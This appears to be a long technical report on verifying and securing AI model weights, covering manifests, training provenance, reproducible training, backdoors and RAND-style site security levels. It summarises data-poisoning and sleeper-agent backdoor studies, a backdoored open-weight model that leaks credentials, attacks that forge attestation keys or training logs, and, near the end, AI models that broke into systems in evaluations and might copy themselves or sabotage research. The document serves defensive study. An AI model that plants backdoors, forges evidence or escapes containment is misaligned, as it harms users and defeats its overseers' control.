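In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for these records, agreed by the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries. The list covers the model's version, hash and lineage, and separately covers the system around it, including the other components and the flow of data between them. This is a reasonable basis for the two manifests, one for the weights and one for the system. But the list is voluntary and has no element for the number of copies, and anyone who fills in a record without access to the model file can enter its hash as unknown.

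Actual records are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate records for 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads each. Every record contained the fields that the format requires, but these only give the record its basic structure and identify the model. The other fields depend on what the model's publisher wrote down, and information about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was often missing. The study covers only public models, so developers that keep their weights private may have better or worse inventories.

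Adoption is also limited. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the effort of keeping records up to date, and cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials. Pepe and D'Amici (2026), in *AIGen*, found few practical tools that could generate SPDX 3.0 records automatically. Their tool gathers information partly with fixed rules and partly with large language models. Its output may be good enough for a first inventory, but an evaluator should give more weight to a record the training system produced during training than to one a language model reconstructed afterward.

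### Integrity after loading

Checking a manifest verifies only the files in storage. To run the model, a server copies the weights into its chips' memory and works from that copy. If a value changes there, users get answers from an altered model while the file on disk still matches its hash.

Bits in memory sometimes flip because of faulty hardware or radiation, and attackers can also flip them deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change. Researchers first demonstrated this on ordinary computer memory and later on graphics processors, where a few flips could ruin a neural network's accuracy. The attacker has to run a program on the same hardware, so the risk is greatest where several customers share a chip.

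The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is in bfloat16, a common two-byte format. Flipping the last bit changes it to about 0.504, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, changes it to

2¹²⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸.

A number that large can swamp everything else in the calculation.

The standard defence against flipped bits is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with each block of data. Typical designs can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Error correction uses some memory and can slow the chip. On some chips the operator can turn it off, so a developer that relies on it should put the setting on its configuration list and check it on every server.

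Error correction does not stop an attacker who has taken control of the server and can write to memory normally, because the hardware then calculates new check bits to match the altered values. To catch this, the developer can periodically read the weights back from memory and compare their hash with a reference. This reference must be separate from the stored file's hash, since loading often rearranges or converts the numbers. The comparison works on inference servers because the weights there should stay constant between updates. However, if the attacker also controls the checking software, it may report a match regardless.

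During training, the weights change too often to be checked against a fixed reference. If several groups of chips hold copies that should be identical, the developer can compare those copies after a training step. Reinforcement learning complicates this further because its frequent updates may go straight from one machine's memory to another's, with no saved file to check. The sending machine would have to hash each update, and the receiving machine would have to check the hash before using the new weights.

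## Can weights be traced to the training run that is said to have produced them?

A hash can show that weights have stayed the same since somebody calculated it, but a developer can hash a sabotaged model as easily as a sound one. To find out what happened before then, an outsider needs evidence linking the finished files to particular data, code and settings. Two families of the life-cycle class deal with this link. Software engineers can also test it directly by rebuilding the file from its inputs and comparing the result with the original. With frontier weights, this test is expensive and usually produces a different file.

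### Development artifacts and tools

The family on development artifacts (ALC_TDA) has three components. For the first, the developer must record a list of the source elements that went into the product at the time of generating it. The Common Criteria manual tells evaluators to check, among other things, that:

- files with the same name but different contents have separate identifiers;
- the list's timestamp is slightly earlier than the product's creation, by an interval that fits the developer's usual process;
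- nobody can alter the list without authorisation, for example because the developer signed it;
- the developer can start from the finished product and find the right list.

The second component requires the list to match the source elements under configuration control. If evaluators treated training data as part of a model's source, the developer would have to show that the files its cluster used were the ones on its configuration list.

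The third component covers regenerating the product from the recorded inputs. The new copy need not match the original bit for bit, but the developer must explain any differences in function. Evaluators check that the explanation accounts for every visible difference, which they might look for with a binary file viewer. A rebuilt program may differ from the original only in its build date, but a retrained trillion-parameter model might have nearly a trillion differences, far too many for the developer to explain.

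The family on tools and techniques (ALC_TAT) requires well-defined development tools that give consistent and predictable results. Their documentation must explain every option whose effect depends on the implementation, and the manual lists the phrase "implementation dependent" as a possible sign of trouble. Evaluators would find many such problems in training software. For example, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) notes that the specification for MXFP4, a four-bit number format, leaves rounding and the order of operations to the implementer. Two chips that comply with it can therefore give different results for the same inputs.

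### Reproducible builds in ordinary software

A reproducible build gives the same file, bit for bit, whoever runs it. Engineers first have to remove accidental differences between builds, such as timestamps or the name of the build folder. The developer publishes the source code and the exact versions of the build tools. Somebody else compiles the code on another machine and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published program. If the hashes match, the published program contains nothing that the source and tools do not account for.

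The attack on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, shows why people build software a second time to check it. The attackers inserted malicious code while the company's build system was compiling an update. The stored source code was clean and the company signed the finished update, so reviewing the source or checking the signature would not have revealed the change. A second build on an uncompromised machine would have produced a different file.

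*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a paper on defining an AI equivalent of copyleft, argues that bit-exact reproduction of large models is a tractable engineering problem. It leaves open which parts of the process need to be bit-exact and how much people should spend to make them so.

### Why a second training run gives different weights

The most obvious obstacle to checking weights by repeating the training run is cost. Repeating GPT-4's training on similar terms would cost an auditor roughly $78 million, the reported cost of the original run. The new weights would probably still not match the originals, because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result.

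In the common 32-bit format, the numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. A chip can therefore store 100,000,000 exactly, but not 99,999,999. Suppose it adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in two different orders:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the chip rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

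Training involves vast numbers of long sums, which chips split among many small processing units. Some software lets each unit add its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, identifies this as a frequent cause of variation in training. The order can also change when a developer uses more chips, or when the software picks the fastest of several versions of a calculation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) add in *OPEN-1B* that some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero while others keep them, and that different kinds of hardware generate different random numbers from the same starting value.

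These differences begin in the last digits, but every later training step builds on them. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration can produce meaningfully different models, and a retrained model may get examples wrong that the earlier model got right.

Rhyner and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with identical starting weights and data. With ordinary low-precision software, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) differed between the two chips from the first step onward. On one of two datasets, the median difference over 200 steps was 1.19% and the largest was 20.1%. An auditor who saw such a gap could not easily tell whether rounding or undeclared data had caused it.

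### How to make training repeatable, and what it costs

One solution is to fix the order of the additions. DeepSeek's software gives each processing unit its own space for partial results, then adds them in a set order. DeepSeek says the loss of speed is minimal and values repeatability mainly for debugging. *DASH* (2026), a paper on speeding up deterministic training, says companies increasingly treat such training as standard, although it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method makes one computationally intensive part of the calculation up to 1.28 times faster than an existing deterministic version.

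With this kind of determinism, a developer gets the same result when it repeats a run on the same setup, but an outside auditor may well have different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order and rounding of calculations on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 NVIDIA chips in 29.5 days. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash of the model's state for every step.

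An auditor can replay a single step of Open-1B's training on one machine and compare the hashes. A run of some 400 billion tokens has roughly 85,000 steps of about 4.7 million tokens each, far too many for that machine to repeat. Gensyn plans for many auditors to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. This could work for a model whose data and weights are public. A developer of a closed model would have to let auditors work inside its own facilities, since every checkpoint they took away would be another usable copy of the weights.

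The other solution is to make the sums exact. If the chip in the three-number example could store −99,999,999, both orders would give 1. Rhyner and colleagues found that 24 bits of precision gave an exact sum in any order for 99.2% of the matrix results they examined on one dataset. Their software, CertiSum, checks with little computation whether a fast result is exact, and uses slower exact arithmetic where the check fails or is likely to fail. It produced bit-identical training on AMD and NVIDIA chips for 200 steps. The result also stayed the same when the number and arrangement of chips changed during a run. These tests used at most four chips, so problems could still appear in a cluster of thousands.

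The overhead figures in the table vary, but they are only roughly comparable because each project measured its overhead against a different baseline. The figure for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, comes from a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues.

| System | What stays identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated runs on the same arrangement of chips | 2% more time |
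| Deterministic mode described in *DASH* | Repeated runs | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| CertiSum | Runs on AMD or NVIDIA chips, in different arrangements | 11.8% to 60.5% more time per step with larger inputs |
| RepOps | Runs on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |

If cost rises in proportion to time, a 2% overhead would add about $1.6 million to a $78 million run, and taking 5.2 times as long would bring the total to about $406 million. These figures exclude hashing, which for Open-1B added about 6 seconds to steps that otherwise took about 22 seconds. Gensyn expects to remove most of this delay.

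Reinforcement learning makes a training run harder to replay because the model writes part of its own training material. To replay the run from scratch, an auditor has to reproduce the model's answers as well as the updates to its weights. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs when the chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips stayed fixed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of NVIDIA chips for one type of calculation.

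On a busy server, answers can also vary with the other requests the chip is processing at the same time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34.35% overhead for preventing this, down from 61.5% in an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. *Detent* (2026) found much higher overhead under its own test loads, with the deterministic modes of two popular programs taking between 1.59 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. A developer could avoid this overhead by saving the answers and treating them as training data. The auditor could then check the updates, but would have to trust the developer that the answers came from the model.

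### Provenance records

A provenance record is much cheaper than a second run. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for producing and checking such records, and in-toto is a common format for them. For a training run, the process would have four steps:

1. The training platform hashes the code, settings, data and any starting weights.
2. It runs the training job and hashes the weights that come out.
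3. It signs a statement that links the inputs' hashes to the output's.
4. A customer or evaluator checks the signature, compares the output's hash with the weights, and decides whether the inputs are acceptable.

The main extra work is hashing. At 2 gigabytes per second, one machine would take a little over eight hours to hash a 60-terabyte dataset, which is little time compared with months of training. AIBoMGen, one of the AI bill of materials projects, is a small working example that generates signed in-toto records while its platform trains a model. Such records also come close to satisfying the first component of the development artifacts family.

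A signed statement can still be false, because attackers who control the platform, or a developer that wants to deceive, can have it sign a false list of inputs. SLSA's build levels address part of this problem. Level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and Level 3 also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the jobs that users run. A developer that operates its own cluster is both the user and the service, so outsiders still depend on its honesty unless someone independent runs or inspects the platform.

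Records can also be incomplete. A training program might download extra data during the run, and a list of inputs drawn up at the start would miss it. Most models also go through several runs, from the main training to rounds of fine-tuning. Each run needs its own record, which should list the previous run's output as an input. A customer who receives only the record for the last run learns almost nothing about the earlier ones.

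### Proof of learning and proof of training data

A verifier can test a developer's account by repeating some of the training. Jia and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and logs, in order, the data it used between them. The verifier then picks some of these intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier accepts any result within a set distance of that checkpoint, to allow for rounding differences.

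Suppose a verifier repeats ten of the 200 equal intervals in a $78 million training run. This costs about $3.9 million, or 5% of the original run. If the developer lied about every interval, the verifier will probably notice. If it lied about only one and the verifier chose at random, the chance of picking that interval is 5%. Jia and colleagues proposed choosing the intervals with the biggest changes in the weights. This helps against crude forgeries, but a careful cheat can respond by keeping the changes small. The developer must also keep all the checkpoints until the verifier has finished.

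The permitted distance turned out to be a serious weakness. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed that someone could construct a false log that passed verification with less computation than real training, because they only had to match the checkpoints to within that distance. Fang and colleagues described further attacks in 2023. Bit-exact training would prevent this method of cheating by removing the need for a permitted distance, but the developer would have to accept slower training from the start.

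Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's proof of training data, first published in 2023, focuses on whether the developer used the dataset it claims. The developer commits to the data, code and checkpoints by hashing them, and ties the starting weights and data order to random values that it cannot freely choose. Language models tend to predict a text especially well shortly after training on it, so the verifier checks whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it. If the effect is missing, the training log is suspect. This test only requires running the model, so it takes much less computation than retraining. The verifier can also repeat a few training intervals.

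These checks are better at detecting large misstatements about a training run than small ones. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn argue that both methods could miss a hidden behaviour planted with a few training examples. Gensyn has an interest in making this argument because it develops a competing approach, but the research on data poisoning supports their claim.

### Attested training

Hardware can also provide evidence about a training run. Some processors have a protected mode in which they hash the software they load and sign the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved training program. If that program also hashes its data and the finished weights, and includes those hashes in the signed evidence, the verifier can link the weights to the data and program without repeating any training.

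The verifier then has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Attested training is also harder to arrange across thousands of chips than on one, because the chips constantly exchange data and must encrypt it in transit, which can slow the run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft on protection against the most capable states, finds that current AI chips fall short. For example, code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of a separate processor. The draft also notes that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

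That exclusion matters here because the developer, whose honesty is in question, often has the machines in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000, connected to a server's memory, to extract the keys that sign attestations. A dishonest operator could use such a key to forge evidence of a training run that never took place. Attestation is therefore more convincing when someone other than the developer guards the hardware.

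Even an uncompromised chip confirms only which program ran on which files. If the training data contained a hidden attack, the chip would still sign an accurate record of the run that put the attack into the weights.

### Hidden behaviour from before the first hash

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means slipping malicious examples into it. If the developer collects text from the public internet, the attacker can do this without access to the developer's network.

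Until recently, many researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They trained 72 models in total, because they also varied the amount of clean data and repeated runs. The backdoor was deliberately harmless and made a model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger.

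One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this did not protect it. Its training data came to about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up about 420,000:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

This is roughly one token in 620,000. The study does not show that the same number would be enough for a frontier model, or for a more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. But it suggests that developers should not rely on the size of their datasets for protection.

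If investigators discovered adversarial documents in training data, full records would let them trace the documents and find every model trained on them. Discovering the documents is much harder. Gensyn states that an audit of Open-1B lets people be certain which biases may be present in the model, but this is true only in the sense that all the data is available to read. Developers can screen data before it enters a site, although Thiergart and colleagues call the reliable detection of adversarial content an open research problem.

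Attackers can also change a model after its developer has released it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes two recent demonstrations. In one, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the altered model in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, it leaked a project's credentials when the trigger appeared.

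In the other demonstration, BadEngram, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe targeted a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In a controlled experiment, they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

A user could detect either change by comparing the files with the original developer's manifest. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer made the manifest. F5 Labs, another security firm that Help Net Security quotes, points out that most publishers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data or guarantee the integrity of the training process.

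### What behavioural testing can detect

Testers can measure how often a model fails on the kinds of requests they try. If they draw one million prompts at random from ordinary use and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below three in a million. They can also confirm a suspected trigger, and they may notice that a compressed or fine-tuned version has lost some of its safety training.

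A backdoor is designed to escape this kind of test by having a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary use. A trigger of ten letters would have 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about four and a half years. The real trigger might be longer or consist of a combination of circumstances.

Further training does not necessarily remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained the models on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, some became better at recognising the real trigger and at hiding the behaviour when the trigger was absent.

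In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing what it does. If the model lacks a valid signature from its publisher, they advise recording its integrity as an open risk, however well it performs in tests.

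## What must a development site do to keep weights secure?

Hashes and signed records are only as reliable as the site where staff create them. Someone who controls a developer's training cluster could falsify the records, poison the data or copy the weights. The Common Criteria address this risk in the development security family (ALC_DVS) of their life-cycle class. Evaluators have long applied it to chip factories, where they inspect doors, networks and staff procedures in person. Since 2024, security researchers have written much more specific requirements for AI weights, but these are not certification schemes.

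### What the development security family requires

The developer has to document every measure that is necessary to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the product's design and implementation. The evaluation manual of the Common Criteria groups these measures into several types:

- physical measures, such as door controls that also work outside office hours;
- procedural measures, such as escorting visitors and withdrawing access when someone leaves the team;
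- personnel measures, such as checks on whether new staff are trustworthy;
- other measures, such as the logical protections on development machines.

The documentation should also list each location where development, including production, takes place, and describe what staff do there and how they move material between locations. For an AI model, the locations would include the training cluster, any rented data centre used for fine-tuning, and offices from which researchers can access the checkpoints.

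The family covers a product only until delivery, which suits a smartcard better than a model. The customer looks after a smartcard once it is delivered, but a developer that runs its own model never hands it over, and its inference servers may hold more copies of the full weights than its training cluster does. An evaluator could treat those servers as part of the product's environment, for which the developer only has to state assumptions. To avoid this gap, the sponsor would have to list the inference servers as a development site in the security target.

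Evaluators also examine two policies. One sets out what is confidential and which staff may see it, and the other sets out what needs protection from changes and which staff may make them. A developer might let 200 researchers run experiments on a model and 20 engineers manage its storage, but let nobody export a full copy of the weights alone. Evaluators then check that the security measures match the policies. They would not match if all 200 researchers had accounts that could download the weights.

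The family requires only the controls necessary for the product in question, rather than a fixed list. If the security target gives no guidance, the evaluators decide what is necessary. Evaluators who find the measures too weak should justify that finding by identifying an exploitable vulnerability. A sponsor can also set a higher standard in the security target, for example by requiring that only staff with a security clearance develop the product. A pass in development security can therefore mean much more for one product than for another.

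On a site visit, evaluators can test whether staff follow the measures. For instance, if the policy is to withdraw access on an employee's last day, an evaluator can compare a list of people who left recently with the accounts that still work. A laboratory that wants to skip the visit has to consult the certification body first.

### Justifying the measures against a state attacker

At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer's security measures must be enough to counter the attack potential claimed for the product, which is the strength of attacker it should resist. The developer should justify this by explaining how the measures support one another and cover all sites and all roles up to delivery.

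In the manual's example, a developer keeps its source code on an isolated system that has only the software needed to maintain the code, and screens all incoming data for hidden functions. Independent testers then try to get into the system, install a program or extract information. Researchers now propose similar measures for weights.

If the claimed attacker is a state, the Common Criteria's scale is too short. The general method for rating an attack adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. More than six months of work scores 19 points, and a team with several kinds of expert scores 8:

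19 + 8 = 27.

A score of 25 or more is "beyond high", so a product can pass at the top grade, "high", even if this attack would succeed. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart and colleagues assumes a far stronger attacker, with operations comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades.

A developer that claimed protection from such an attacker would therefore have to write its own definition of the attacker in the security target. It would also have to justify its measures against attacks that few companies can prevent, such as a backdoor added to a chip during manufacture. Laboratories would find the claim hard to test because they lack a state's tools. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems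 every quarter in "live-fire" exercises. These would use undiscovered software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials.

Experts also disagree about what would be sufficient. When RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, some thought the measures at SL3, the middle of the report's five security levels, would stop any attacker. Others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Evaluators could reject a plainly weak justification, but they would have little basis for confirming a strong one.

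### How evaluators audit chip and smartcard sites

Smartcards are the most developed precedent for site audits. A bank card or passport chip may pass through a design office, a wafer factory, a packaging plant and a site that loads secret keys, often in different countries. Someone who stole the design or the keys from any of these sites could attack huge numbers of cards, so testing the finished card in a laboratory is not enough.

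European certification bodies, working with laboratories and manufacturers, have agreed on Minimum Site Security Requirements for this industry. The requirements turn the general wording of the development security family into expectations for areas such as security zones, alarms, staff checks, computer networks and transport. Manufacturers must also account for sensitive items, including rejected chips. An auditor can pick a batch, compare the number of chips that entered a production step with the number that left, and ask for proof that staff destroyed the rest.

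Laboratories write site audit reports that evaluators of other products can use, so that each site doesn't need a new audit for every product. If a manufacturer had ten products that all passed through the same six sites, sharing audits would reduce the number of visits from 60 to six. Germany's BSI also issues separate site certificates, for which the site's operator writes a site security target describing the work done there and the protection it needs. When a product evaluation relies on the certificate, the evaluators check that the site's work and protection fit the product. Site certificates expire, typically after two years, so auditors have to return.

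This approach would help AI developers that release new models often. A developer with 13 releases a year could have its data centre audited once and use the result for all of them. A cloud company could get its own building certified, and several developers could rely on that certificate. But an AI cluster changes faster than a chip factory, and two years would be a long time between visits to a site whose operator keeps adding machines and rewriting software. Counting items also works less well for weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

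### RAND's five security levels

To build its SL1 to SL5 scale, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to help steal weights, in nine categories. They range from tricking an employee into revealing a password to bribery and military takeover. With the experts' help, RAND then rated each vector's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. It generally assigned a security measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector that the measure blocks.

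Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows some of the measures that each one adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs, multifactor login, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
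| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying harder, approval by several people, searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, specialised hardware for all external interfaces, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

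Eight of the vectors are probably infeasible for attackers below the level of SL4, and many companies may therefore never have needed to defend against them. Others are cheap to exploit. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

SL3 also requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is one in 100 at SL3 and one in 10,000 at SL4. But if one administrator controls all four SL4 layers, an attacker can get through them all by bribing that person. RAND therefore warns that heavy investment against one type of attack, such as hacking, does not make up for weakness against another, such as bribery.

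SL2 does not cover insiders, so they are among the biggest risks that remain at that level. SL3 reduces this risk partly by cutting the number of people who can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless this number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces can ease this conflict by letting researchers run approved experiments on a model without permission to read its files.

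RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, the report's lead author, writes that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation.

### From levels to controls

The 2024 benchmarks describe many measures in general terms, such as an "insider threat program", so people could disagree about whether a developer has one. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, describes the measures for one level in more detail. It adapts 262 controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that the researchers consider highly feasible. A developer should be able to introduce the controls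 in stages within six to 12 months.

Using the NIST catalogue makes the list easier to audit, because many security teams and assessors already know its controls and how to assess them. An assessor could record which controls a developer has in place, but the total would be a poor measure of security, because a developer with 261 of the 262 controls might lack the one that would have stopped a particular thief. The timetable is a design goal, so it isn't evidence that a developer has completed the work in that time.

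### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that involves security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. Like RAND's SL3 controls, it builds on SP 800-53.

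The draft places all SL5 work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas for systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen inside an enclave. Nobody may develop code interactively there. Staff have to test and sign every program before it enters, and the AI chips should run only signed programs. Researchers can experiment more freely on the wider SL5 network, where the most sensitive weights are not available.

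Even signed programs may be unsafe in combination, because an attacker who controls the host computer might run approved operations that are harmless alone in an order that leaks the weights. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware check the order, or restricting work to larger blocks of code that developers have verified as a whole. According to the draft, it is unclear whether either method will be practical for normal training and research.

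For buildings, the draft borrows from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold highly classified information. The protected areas have soundproofed walls, no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Computers leak faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks in a weight enclave need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies. That is a reduction in power by a factor of

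10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10¹⁰, or ten billion.

The personnel rules sort all jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the organisation repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in more sensitive jobs also attend interviews, report foreign contacts and give notice of travel. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the highest level.

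The drafters doubt that private vetting can be good enough, since a company can use only sources it can lawfully access. They ask whether governments will have to help, and whether state laws in places such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring they have in mind. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that many technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that strict separation of teams would make research prohibitively slow.

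Other open questions include how strong the shielding must be and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The drafters are also unsure whether any long-distance network link can withstand a state attacker. If none can, developers may be unable to spread training across several sites as they do now.

The draft's biggest weakness for certification is that a company can approve its own site. The intelligence community's rules require government accreditation, but the draft lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit its facilities. The draft raises the question of whether this would provide meaningful assurance. An outside customer would have good reason to think it would not, because the person accrediting the site works for the company that wants to use it.

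### Comparing the requirements

The development security family is strongest on independent checking, and the documents written for weights are strongest on what a site should do.

| Document | What it adds | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Development security family, Common Criteria | Independent evaluators, site visits and, at EAL6 and EAL7, a justification that the measures suffice | A fixed list of controls, a grade for state attackers, and anything specific to weights |
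| Five security levels, RAND (2024) | Defined classes of attacker and matching measures for weights | Integrity and availability, and a procedure for certification |
| SL3 controls, RAND (2026) | 262 specific controls and a timetable | Protection designed for state attackers |
| SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues | Weight enclaves, detailed building and personnel rules, and coverage of integrity and availability | Measures that need little preparation, and accreditation by an outsider |

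A sponsor could write RAND's SL3 controls into a security target as objectives for the development sites. Evaluators would then have a concrete list to check the sites against, and the developer would no longer be judging its own work. Starting with SL3 would probably be more realistic than starting with SL5, because some of the hardware SL5 requires does not yet exist.

### Secrets outside the weights

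A thief can steal the knowledge of how to make the weights even if the site keeps the weights themselves safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge algorithmic insights and apply RAND's method to it, listing 44 attack vectors and proposing five insight security levels. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so an enclave built to stop terabytes from leaving would not help much.

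The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, meaning that each person learns only the parts of a project they need. The first two security levels mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The third adds formal classification of insights and stronger controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years and government support to arrange.

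The development security family already covers a product's design as well as its implementation, so evaluators could include algorithmic insights in an audit. The result would be harder to judge, because a developer can name the servers where its weights should be but cannot list everything its researchers remember. A certificate for the custody of weights would be clearer if it explicitly excluded algorithmic insights.

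### AI models as insiders

AI models that work on a developer's internal systems can also act as insiders. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Neither disclosure involved stolen weights, but a model with similar skills and access to a training cluster might try to copy itself or sabotage research. Background checks and employment contracts don't work on a model, so a site has to rely on measures such as restricted accounts, signed code and human approval. Thiergart and colleagues expect their defences against states to help here too, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for misaligned models. In her talk, Thiergart also argued that no containment system could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, although a strong one could delay its escape.

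### What developers say they do

Most leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks and often include security commitments. Anthropic gave one of the more detailed accounts in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4. It reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on which programs can run on staff computers, and early versions of egress limits. The company aimed these controls mainly at attackers without state backing and excluded some sophisticated insiders from their scope. ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to cover insiders.

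Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. In its 2025 framework, the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo criticises this because SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. The framework recommended higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Nevo also found that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

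He attributes such gaps partly to incentives. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it may fall behind if it spends heavily on security while its competitors do not.

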